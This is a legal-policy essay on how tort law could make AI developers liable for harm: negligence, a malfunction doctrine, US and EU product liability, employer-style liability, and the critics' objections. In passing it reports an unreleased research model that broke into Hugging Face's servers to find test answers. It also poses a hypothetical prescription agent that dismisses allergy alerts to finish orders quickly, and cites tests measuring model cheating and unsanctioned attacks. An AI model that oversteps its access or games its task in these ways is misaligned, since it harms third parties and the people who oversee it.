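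An English judge gave the traditional reply in *Powell v Fall* (1880), a case about a traction engine whose sparks set fire to a haystack. If a machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, he said, it is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This assumes that the owner's earnings are a good measure of what the machine is worth, which is probably not true of a chatbot with a free version and several competitors.

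Liability also affects smaller choices than whether to offer a function. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever that happens, its safest course is to make the model refuse far more often than is good for everyone else. Having to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified brings the developer's interests closer to the public's.

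Courts are starting to see cases like these. A Florida pastor has alleged that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A court applying negligence law could treat the two cases very differently. Explaining what symptoms might mean helps many people, but planning someone's withdrawal from a vital drug without a doctor is a much narrower service, and a developer could block it without depriving others of much.

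The medical examples are persuasive against strict liability for everything, but they don't count against the narrower proposals, since nobody thinks answering questions about painkillers is abnormally dangerous in the way blasting is. Ramakrishnan replies to those proposals separately, doubting that courts could draw a clear line around abnormally dangerous abilities. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software does, or one that finds them in simple software. The same skill also helps defenders repair the flaws, so releasing a dangerous model might sometimes make people safer overall.

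That point is fair for released models, but it is weaker for an unreleased research model like the main one in the Hugging Face breach. Testing that model may have produced useful safety knowledge, but no patients or defenders would have lost a service if OpenAI had run fewer tests.

### Would subsidies solve the problem?

Economists' standard answer to external benefits is to pay for them separately. Ramakrishnan quotes Steven Shavell's view that the right combination is strict liability with subsidies. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, agrees. He points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies. He regards excusing developers from liability for some of the harm they cause as another subsidy, and a badly targeted one, because it rewards a firm for imposing risks whether or not its model does much good.

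Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change the developer's choice about any particular function. Suppose a function earns r, causes harm costing h, and the developer receives a general subsidy S. Under strict liability its profit is

with the function: S + r − h

without it: S

The subsidy appears in both lines, so the developer offers the function only if r is greater than h, however large S is. In the diagnosis example, r is $20 million and h is $50 million, so even with a billion-dollar grant the developer would be $30 million better off without the function. Only a payment of more than $30 million tied to that function would change the decision. Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature is likely to enact such a scheme, and that running one would take a great deal of expertise. Someone would have to set a payment for each of thousands of functions and revise it with every new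 model.

He is right about the arithmetic, and probably about legislatures. But negligence leaves the pricing problem to judges and juries, who have to weigh the benefits to strangers while the victim's family is in the courtroom. Weil, like Porcaro, thinks courts would find strict liability easier to apply. Ramakrishnan concedes that legal costs and mistaken verdicts would make developers too cautious even under negligence. His remedy is for judges to dismiss many weak claims early, by ruling that the developer owed no duty or clearly did not breach it, so a lot depends on how well judges do this.

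### When nobody owes a duty

Ramakrishnan also finds two gaps in current negligence law. First, a developer can be careless and its model can do something outrageous even though no one owed the victim a duty of care.

An AI agent like the one in Weil's example, which commits fraud to make an internet business profitable, causes purely economic loss. Cardozo's warning about "indeterminate" liability comes from *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants who had carelessly audited a company owed nothing to a lender that relied on their report. A developer whose model commits fraud is in much the same legal position. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and says things that sound like share tips. The trader owes nothing to anyone who acts on them, and under current doctrine a court has no reason to treat the developer differently.

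Emotional harm raises the same problem. If a chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress, the child may have no negligence claim. Courts allow claims for emotional harm only in limited situations, such as when the person suing was in physical danger, saw a close relative killed, or had a special relationship with the defendant.

A general duty not to cause distress or financial loss would go too far. Some people grieved when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model they had grown attached to, and Ramakrishnan doesn't think they should be able to sue over it. He would instead require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a human did them. The victim would still have to show that the developer had been careless.

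He offers several grounds for this duty. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated less as a result. Courts have also created new torts, such as those protecting privacy, when the law fell behind what most people thought was right. The best argument is that the developer made the agent. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee it should have known was a risk. The bank had only hired that employee, whereas a developer has trained the model that commits the fraud.

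Ramakrishnan also describes a model that repeatedly gets into someone's database without damaging anything, but forces the owner to spend heavily on investigating. A person who did that might violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, yet tort law currently offers no remedy. The duty he proposes could provide one if the developer had been careless.

A court would still have to decide what counts as fraud by something that may have no intentions. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead propose factors for deciding when the law should treat a model's conduct as intentional, without giving the model legal personhood. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 makes a similar comparison but does not require carelessness.

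### Inferring fault from a malfunction

The second gap is the cost of proving carelessness. The developer holds the evidence, and few outsiders can explain it to a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent experts used to work for frontier developers, may still own shares in them, and need the developers' permission to study the models. A victim with a good claim might therefore settle for little or never sue.

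His solution is a malfunction doctrine. If a victim shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by urging someone to kill themselves or by confirming a psychotic user's delusions, the case would go to the jury even without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the victim, but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had probably taken reasonable care.

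A broad definition of malfunction would bring back the problem of withheld functions. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible definitions. One draws on *Law-Following AI* (2025), which he wrote with Cullen O'Keefe and others, and covers conduct that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it. Another covers behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety, and a third covers behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions. A chatbot that invented plainly false medical facts might count as malfunctioning, but one that gave a reasonable but wrong diagnosis would not.

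This closely resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, whose classic example is a barrel that falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) likewise suggests inferring fault without direct evidence. The older version of *res ipsa* depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this test is of little use for AI, because control does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The newer version depends on whether this type of accident ordinarily results from negligence by someone in the defendant's position.

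Everyone knows that a barrel falling from a warehouse window usually means someone was careless. Whether a frontier model's harmful output supports the same inference depends on how careful developers generally are. Suppose a careless developer's chatbot encourages self-harm in 10 of every million conversations, and a careful developer's does so in one. If careless developers handle half of all conversations, they cause about 91% of the incidents, so inferring carelessness is reasonable. If they handle only 5%, they cause about a third, and the inference would usually blame a developer who had done nothing wrong. The inference therefore becomes less reliable as careful developers handle a larger share of conversations, unless courts update it.

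Ramakrishnan accepts that this would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice. A jury that has read a chatbot's messages to a teenager who has since died may give little weight to the developer's testing records, and under the stronger version a developer with poor records would probably lose. But a developer could still win by showing what it had tested and why it missed the problem, which would be no defence under strict liability.

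The difference matters most for a tendency that nobody knew about. A developer that searched properly and found nothing should escape liability under either version of the malfunction doctrine, and the victim would bear the loss. The doctrine helps victims who don't know what the developer did, but it helps much less when the developer didn't know about the tendency either. The doctrine would still have been useful to Hugging Face, since breaking into another company's servers would be a crime if a person did it, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to explain its monitoring to the jury.

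One objection is that victims who no longer need to prove carelessness will stop looking for evidence of it, so the public will learn less about how developers behave. Ramakrishnan thinks victims will keep looking, because evidence of bad conduct can greatly increase damages.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Courts have so far said little about what reasonable care requires of a chatbot developer. One of the few decisions on the point came in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown negligence. The court held that he could not do so merely by showing that OpenAI knew its model sometimes made mistakes.

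Most of the death cases have not got that far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company whose chatbot he had been talking to. A federal court in Florida refused to throw out the case. Ramakrishnan sees this as some evidence that victims of such shocking behaviour will be able to prove carelessness, but the evidence is weak because a judge at that stage assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided whether they had been careless.

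The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges negligent design and negligent failure to warn, alongside strict product liability. The negligence claims rest more on OpenAI's decisions than on unexpected behavior by the model. According to the family, OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google, and its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. They also say OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). If that is true, the precaution would have imposed little burden on OpenAI, which is what a claimant needs to show under the Hand formula.

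In its answer, OpenAI mainly disputed causation. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects causation to decide most of the negligence claims in this area. A malfunction doctrine wouldn't help plaintiffs prove causation, because it only lets the jury infer carelessness.

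The rulings in 2026 were mostly procedural. In February a California judge grouped *Raine* with at least eight other cases against OpenAI, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The judge reasoned that related state proceedings would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Neither judge decided whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

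Plaintiffs are filing new cases faster than courts are ruling on them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought claims against OpenAI in one week in October 2026.

In some of the cases OpenAI does defend itself by citing what it could not have known about the user, rather than about the model. A woman has alleged that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is harder to make once somebody has told the company about a particular person. In April 2026, after an alleged stalker's former girlfriend sued, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account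 locked for several weeks. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day it first heard of the danger (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

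## The case for treating AI systems as products or as employees

Adam Raine's parents accused OpenAI of both negligence and selling a defective product. In a negligence case a court judges the developer's conduct, but in a product liability case it judges the product, so even a careful developer can lose. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* traces strict product liability to Justice Traynor's separate opinion in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. Traynor thought a manufacturer should pay whenever a defect injures somebody who had no chance to inspect the product.

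The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that a harmful output does not by itself show that an AI system is defective, because every such system makes some mistakes.

### Defects in manufacture, design and warnings

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. One is a manufacturing defect, in which a product departs from its intended design, as when one car leaves the factory with a steering wheel that jams. The manufacturer is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care.

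A design defect affects every copy of a product. Courts have two main tests for one. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which the third Restatement adopts and which is close to the Hand formula, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Some courts use one test and some use both.

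A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks.

### An unpredicted harm under each test

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to process prescriptions. In training, the agent earned high scores for finishing orders quickly. It marks an allergy alert as resolved to complete an order, and the patient nearly dies. Nobody at the developer had seen the agent do this before.

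Whether dismissing the alert counts as a manufacturing defect depends on what the intended design is. If the design is the developer's written rules for the model's behaviour, the dismissal departs from it. So does every other unwanted act, and the developer would be strictly liable for all of them. If the design is the training method, the model has no manufacturing defect, because it is what that method produced.

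Herbosch suggests a position between these two. If the product is the finished set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, the training data resembles a component used in the factory, and bad data could count as a manufacturing defect. He would consider treating inadequate training in general the same way, which would often make developers strictly liable without a new statute.

The idea works well for a tumour detector whose developer trained it on wrongly labelled scans, but it is harder to apply to the clinic's agent, whose training data may have been accurate while the scoring rewarded the wrong thing. A court can check a steering wheel against its design drawing. To call training "inadequate", however, it would have to decide how good the training should have been, which is much the same inquiry as in negligence.

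The patient would also have difficulty with the risk-utility test, because the risk must have been foreseeable. In Herbosch's example of a self-driving car crash, the victim would have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that scenario. But the patient might not need to explain the model's tendency if there was a simple alternative, such as having a nurse confirm every dismissed alert. A rival model that cheats much less in Gray Swan's scenarios could also be evidence that a safer design was possible, although the developer could reply that that model costs more or does other tasks worse.

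Developers are most likely to be liable for surprising outputs under the consumer-expectation test, because it depends on what consumers expected rather than what the developer could foresee. Few people would expect a prescription system to dismiss allergy alerts, for example. But a developer can lower expectations by warning that its model makes mistakes, and the public may come to expect strange behaviour even without a warning. Unpredictability would then protect the developer more as it became better known. In animal law, by contrast, an elephant's keeper is liable because elephants are commonly known to be dangerous.

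A claim based on inadequate warnings would probably fail. Manufacturers have to warn only about dangers they know of or could reasonably foresee, and the warning normally goes to the buyer, which does little to protect a stranger.

Shrestha concludes that harms from an AI system's own judgment do not fit these categories. She proposes that courts consider whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the system's decision, and accepts that the answer might be neither. This approach would give judges more freedom but leave the patient with less certainty.

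Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is more optimistic. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) uses medical devices as its model. AI software in a device can change after a regulator approves it, so she wants more monitoring of devices in use, with lawsuits helping to reveal information that regulators lack. On this view, an unexpected harm also provides information for making the next version safer. This is a good reason to allow claims, but it does not settle whether the first patient harmed should recover damages when no one could have known of the danger.

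Herbosch argues on economic grounds that developers should usually be strictly liable, except where a well-informed deployer chose to rely on the system or where much of the benefit goes to outsiders. He thinks current American rules on design defects are too lenient, but he doesn't see AI's unpredictability as a special problem, because tort law only requires the general category of harm to be foreseeable. However, his article covers only systems that perform specific tasks. The maker of a tumour detector can list the ways its product might hurt someone much more easily than a frontier developer can for its own system.

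### Whether software is a product

These tests apply only if the AI system is a product, and American courts have traditionally reserved that word for tangible things. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product.

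In 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed product liability claims over defects in the chatbot app, but not over the ideas or expression in it. The two are hard to separate when the harm comes from what a chatbot writes, because its words result from its design. The case settled before an appeals court could review the distinction.

Herbosch expects courts to accept AI agents as products. But he notes that product liability has traditionally required a sale, and that a developer that runs its own system and charges for the output looks more like a service provider. Most frontier developers work this way.

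### The European Union's directive

European lawmakers have settled by statute whether software is a product. Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. Recital 13 in the explanatory preamble of the pre-signature text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes clear that software counts even if customers use it through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

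Under the same recital, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2021, in a case about a newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether the defect lay in the information or in the software that produced it.

Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The clinic's patient could therefore sue, but Hugging Face could not because it is a company. Purely economic loss and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own.

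#### Unexpected behaviour and continued learning

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A European developer therefore can't lower the standard with a warning as easily as an American developer can.

Courts must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. Under Recital 32, people may legitimately expect software to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

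This is the directive's clearest rejection of unpredictability as an excuse, but its force is limited because it is a recital, which helps courts interpret the articles and does not create rules of its own. The passage also concerns products that learn after release, while a model's developer may leave it unchanged until the next version. The patient could argue that an unchanged model still develops unexpected behaviour in new situations, which is a natural reading of the passage, though not the only one.

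A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence for defects caused by software or missing safety updates, as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If continuous learning substantially changes an AI system, recital 40 treats it as a new product from that moment.

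#### Help with proof

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. If it fails to, the court presumes the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. An example in the recitals is an exploding glass bottle. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine is similar, but it lets a jury infer carelessness rather than a defect.

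The most important presumption for AI covers technically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example and adds that claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics. The patient could rely on records showing that the agent had probably dismissed the alert, without explaining why it did so. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

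### The development-risk defence

A developer that loses on all these points can still win under Article 11(1)(e) by proving that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law. It is also the clearest rule that lets unpredictability excuse a developer. In negligence, what the developer could have known is one part of deciding whether it took reasonable care, whereas under Article 11(1)(e), proof that nobody could have discovered the defect defeats the claim, even though the claim does not depend on care.

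The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, because Recital 52 sets the standard as the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The EU's previous product liability directive, from 1985, contained a similar defence, and in 1997 the Court of Justice confirmed that only accessible knowledge counts. The court's adviser cited research published only in Chinese, in a local Manchurian journal, as an example of inaccessible knowledge. An AI system's tendency described in a public paper would presumably count as known, but one recorded only in a rival developer's private files might not.

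The defence probably fails when a developer can predict a failure rate but not the individual failures. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for a time they could not tell which bags did. The English High Court held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can detect it in the particular product. By the same reasoning, a developer could not use the defence for an invented fact in a chatbot's answer, because invented facts are a known risk of chatbots.

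An unknown tendency is harder to classify. Nobody knew that the clinic's agent would dismiss allergy alerts, but running it on enough allergy cases would have revealed this. If "could be discovered" means that existing methods would have revealed the defect, the defence will rarely protect a developer that can run its model millions of times before release. If it means that experts would have known what to look for, the defence will succeed much more often. The first reading fits the objective wording better, but courts may hesitate to adopt it because the defence would then rarely apply to software.

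Liability can also depend on when the defect became discoverable. Suppose the developer releases the agent in January 2027 and it injures one patient in March. In June, researchers publish a method that reveals the defect, and in August the agent injures a second patient. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control, so the developer might argue that it is not liable for either injury because nobody could have found the defect in January. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. This favours the second patient, because by August the developer could have found the defect and changed the model.

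Article 18 lets member states depart from the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Even the March patient could therefore win in Finland but might lose in Germany. A state may also remove the defence for further categories of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. It must first notify the European Commission, which has up to six months to give an opinion. A state could use this procedure to remove the defence for frontier models.

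American courts have also considered whether to hold manufacturers liable for dangers that nobody could have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's highest court refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discoloured children's teeth, the court largely confined that ruling to its facts. The third Restatement's definition of a design defect covers only foreseeable risks. So an American victim usually loses unless they can prove that the risk was foreseeable, whereas a European developer is liable for a defect unless it can prove that nobody could have discovered it.

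### When the European rules take effect

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Each member state has to write the new rules into its own law, and until it does, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

Many states have been slow. With just under four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and another twelve that had drafts. The German parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

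The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the testing and development of AI as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act is enough.

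### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or unreasonably dangerous products.

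The bill would settle whether software is a product, but its main test for a defective design follows the third Restatement. The claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The clinic's patient would no longer have to overcome *Winter* or *Rodgers*, but would still have trouble showing that the risk was foreseeable if it came from a tendency nobody had seen before.

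### AI systems as employees

An employer is liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) proposes applying this rule to AI. An AI system has no money and cannot be deterred by lawsuits, so she would hold responsible the person or firm behind it, who can prevent accidents, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. She borrows an example from Jack Balkin, in which a rabbi is responsible for the damage done by his golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

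Mihailis Diamantis makes a similar proposal in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He worries that companies can escape liability by replacing workers with software. He would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's acts as it would be for a human employee's.

If AI systems are treated as employees, a firm's liability depends little on whether it could have predicted what its system would do. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival and caused a crash. His employer had expressly forbidden this but was still liable because the driver was doing his job, however badly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship in a Brooklyn dry dock turned some valves and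 partly sank the dock. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because it was predictable that a crew coming and going might cause some damage, even though nobody could have foreseen that the sailor would turn those valves.

This reasoning would help Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's servers to find the answers to a test, that would probably have been a tort, and the employee would have been pursuing a task OpenAI had set. OpenAI could not have defended itself by showing that it didn't expect the break-in.

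The course-of-employment rule could cause problems, however, because an employer is generally not liable when an employee acts for their own purposes. If courts applied this limit literally to AI, a developer might escape liability for the most alarming kind of behaviour by showing that its model had abandoned the assigned task for some other goal. Diamantis's test of control and benefit largely avoids this problem because it depends on the company's relationship with the system, not on the system's motives.

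#### The standard of a reasonable AI

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong, but only if the employee was at fault. If a careful driver has an unavoidable accident, neither the driver nor the employer has to pay. Applying the same rule to AI means deciding when a system has acted carelessly, and it is not clear what a court should compare the system with.

Suppose that out of 1,000 tumours, doctors miss 30 and a model misses 10, including three that any competent doctor would have caught. If a court compares each miss with what a careful doctor would have done, the developer must pay those three patients. A court that compares overall error rates would award them nothing, because the model misses fewer tumours than doctors do. If the best rival model misses only five, the court might still hold the developer liable, but it would struggle to determine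 which of the missed tumours the rival would have caught.

Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), proposes first judging a computer's act as if a person had done it. He expects computers to eventually become so much safer than people that courts will judge people by the standard of a reasonable computer. Comparing single acts works for driving or reading scans, which people also do, but it is less useful when a model does something no person could, such as working through a million records overnight. The comparison can mislead even for familiar tasks, as Ayres and Balkin's example of the sloppy journalist shows.

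### Internal use and released models

Product liability and employer liability each leave out some of the systems that frontier developers build. American product law normally requires a developer to have sold or distributed the product, which OpenAI never did with the main model in the Hugging Face breach. The European directive covers more. It treats a firm that makes software for its own use as a manufacturer, and it can apply from a product's first commercial use in the Union. It is unclear whether a safety test is a commercial use, and a test run entirely outside the Union would not qualify. The employer comparison fits internal use better, since the firm runs the model itself and chooses its tasks.

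The employee model fits open-weight models badly, because the developer does not assign their tasks and cannot stop a copy from running. Under Diamantis's definition, the employer would usually be whoever runs the copy, and a victim might never find that person.

The European directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company later builds such software into a commercial product, that company is liable for the software's defects, and the original developer is not. A frontier developer that publishes a model might not qualify for the exemption. Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, but some developers publish a model's weights and restrict how people may use them. The recital treats supply in exchange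 for money, or for most uses of personal data, as commercial, but does not mention firms that give a model away to attract customers to their paid services.

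## The case for limiting liability or replacing it with regulation and compensation funds

The European exemption for free software reflects a worry that liability can stop people from making useful things. Critics of AI liability take this worry much further. Most would still hold careless developers liable for some accidents, but they object to liability for dangers nobody could have known about, and many do not want courts to make AI policy.

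### Unknowable dangers in drugs and asbestos

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), women sued the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage, alleging it had injured them in the womb. The Supreme Court of California held that a drug's maker is not strictly liable for a defective design, or for failing to warn of a danger that science could not yet have revealed. Drugs save lives, the court reasoned, and some of the harm they do is unavoidable. A firm that had to pay for unknowable risks would become a "virtual insurer", and would be more likely to be held liable as science advanced.

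The judges admitted that it seemed unjust to protect the makers of thalidomide as fully as the makers of penicillin. But if trial judges decided which drugs deserved protection, no manufacturer could rely on having it, and some might not develop new drugs.

Three years later, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the Supreme Court of California extended the rule on warnings to other products. Carl Anderson, an electrician, had worked near asbestos in a naval shipyard for decades. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" the majority asked. However, it held manufacturers to the best scientific knowledge of the time, so a firm whose own tests wrongly showed a product to be safe could still lose. In 1996 the court confirmed that drug makers are also strictly liable for failing to warn of knowable dangers.

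These decisions protect AI developers less than they might seem to. Justice Mosk, who wrote *Brown*, objected in *Anderson* that he had meant the exception only for prescription drugs. Justice Broussard joined the majority but stressed that its ruling covered only warnings. In his view, a product that is less safe than consumers expect can be defective even if nobody could have known of the danger.

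The injuries blamed on the drug DES appeared only in the children of women who took it, whereas testing can reveal many of an AI model's dangers before release. As with Europe's development-risk defence, how far developers would be protected depends on whether "knowable" dangers include those that such tests would have found. Drug makers also need government approval before they sell a new drug, but American law does not require it for AI models.

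### When nobody knows the risk

Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* makes an economic argument against strict liability for unforeseeable harm. The law usually places strict liability on whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them. That is normally the manufacturer, but if nobody can predict an AI system's behaviour, its developer may know no more about the risk than the victim does. Making the developer pay would not help it foresee the harm, and might lead it to offer fewer useful systems.

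The natural reply is that a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out more. Rachum-Twaig acknowledges that Steven Shavell has argued this, but doubts that the technology lets firms learn more. That doubt was more reasonable in 2020, when the article appeared, than it is now that AISI has tested a model before its release and measured its tendency to launch unsanctioned attacks. Even if both sides were equally ignorant, that would not justify leaving the loss with the victim.

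Insurance raises a similar problem. Rachum-Twaig thinks insurers would find it almost impossible to set premiums for harms that nobody can foresee. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would impose strict liability only where somebody can reduce the risk and insure what remains. He excludes AI financial advice, because a falling market hurts many clients at once. A hidden flaw in a popular model could also hurt many people at once, since every copy has it. But excusing the developer leaves an uninsurable risk with strangers, who are usually even less able to insure against it.

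Critics also point to the American insurance crisis of the 1980s. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, says malpractice premiums had been rising by 30% a year and that towns removed diving boards from their pools. The court in *Brown* cited a childhood vaccine whose price rose from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 went into an insurance reserve. Over roughly the same period, lawsuits over the vaccine rose from one a year to 219.

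Ball calls the expansion of liability a failure but concedes that nobody can say how many lives it saved. The vaccine figures are weak evidence against strict liability specifically, because nearly every state already applied a negligence standard to drugs. The figures suggest that enough negligence claims can also drive up prices.

### Motors, telephones and a magic spring

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects mainly to making developers pay for their customers' misuse. Someone cheated over the telephone cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will become just as basic a technology. He also thinks courts could call almost any misuse of AI foreseeable, because intelligence is involved in everything people do. He imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, sells the water,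 and is then liable for everything anyone does with that intelligence.

Rachum-Twaig worries that hardly any harm from AI will be foreseeable, while Ball worries that all of it will be. But Ball, a leading critic of AI liability, accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. By that reasoning, he might not have excused OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach, which happened 15 months after he wrote this.

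Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, made a related argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models that the governor later vetoed. Ng would regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would stop making useful motors.

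This argument is good for misuse and for firms that use a sound model foolishly, but it is weaker for tendencies that come from training. Unlike a blender's motor, a model may learn to cheat when it has trouble with a task. If it does, every firm that builds on it gets a tendency that the firm did not create and may be unable to detect.

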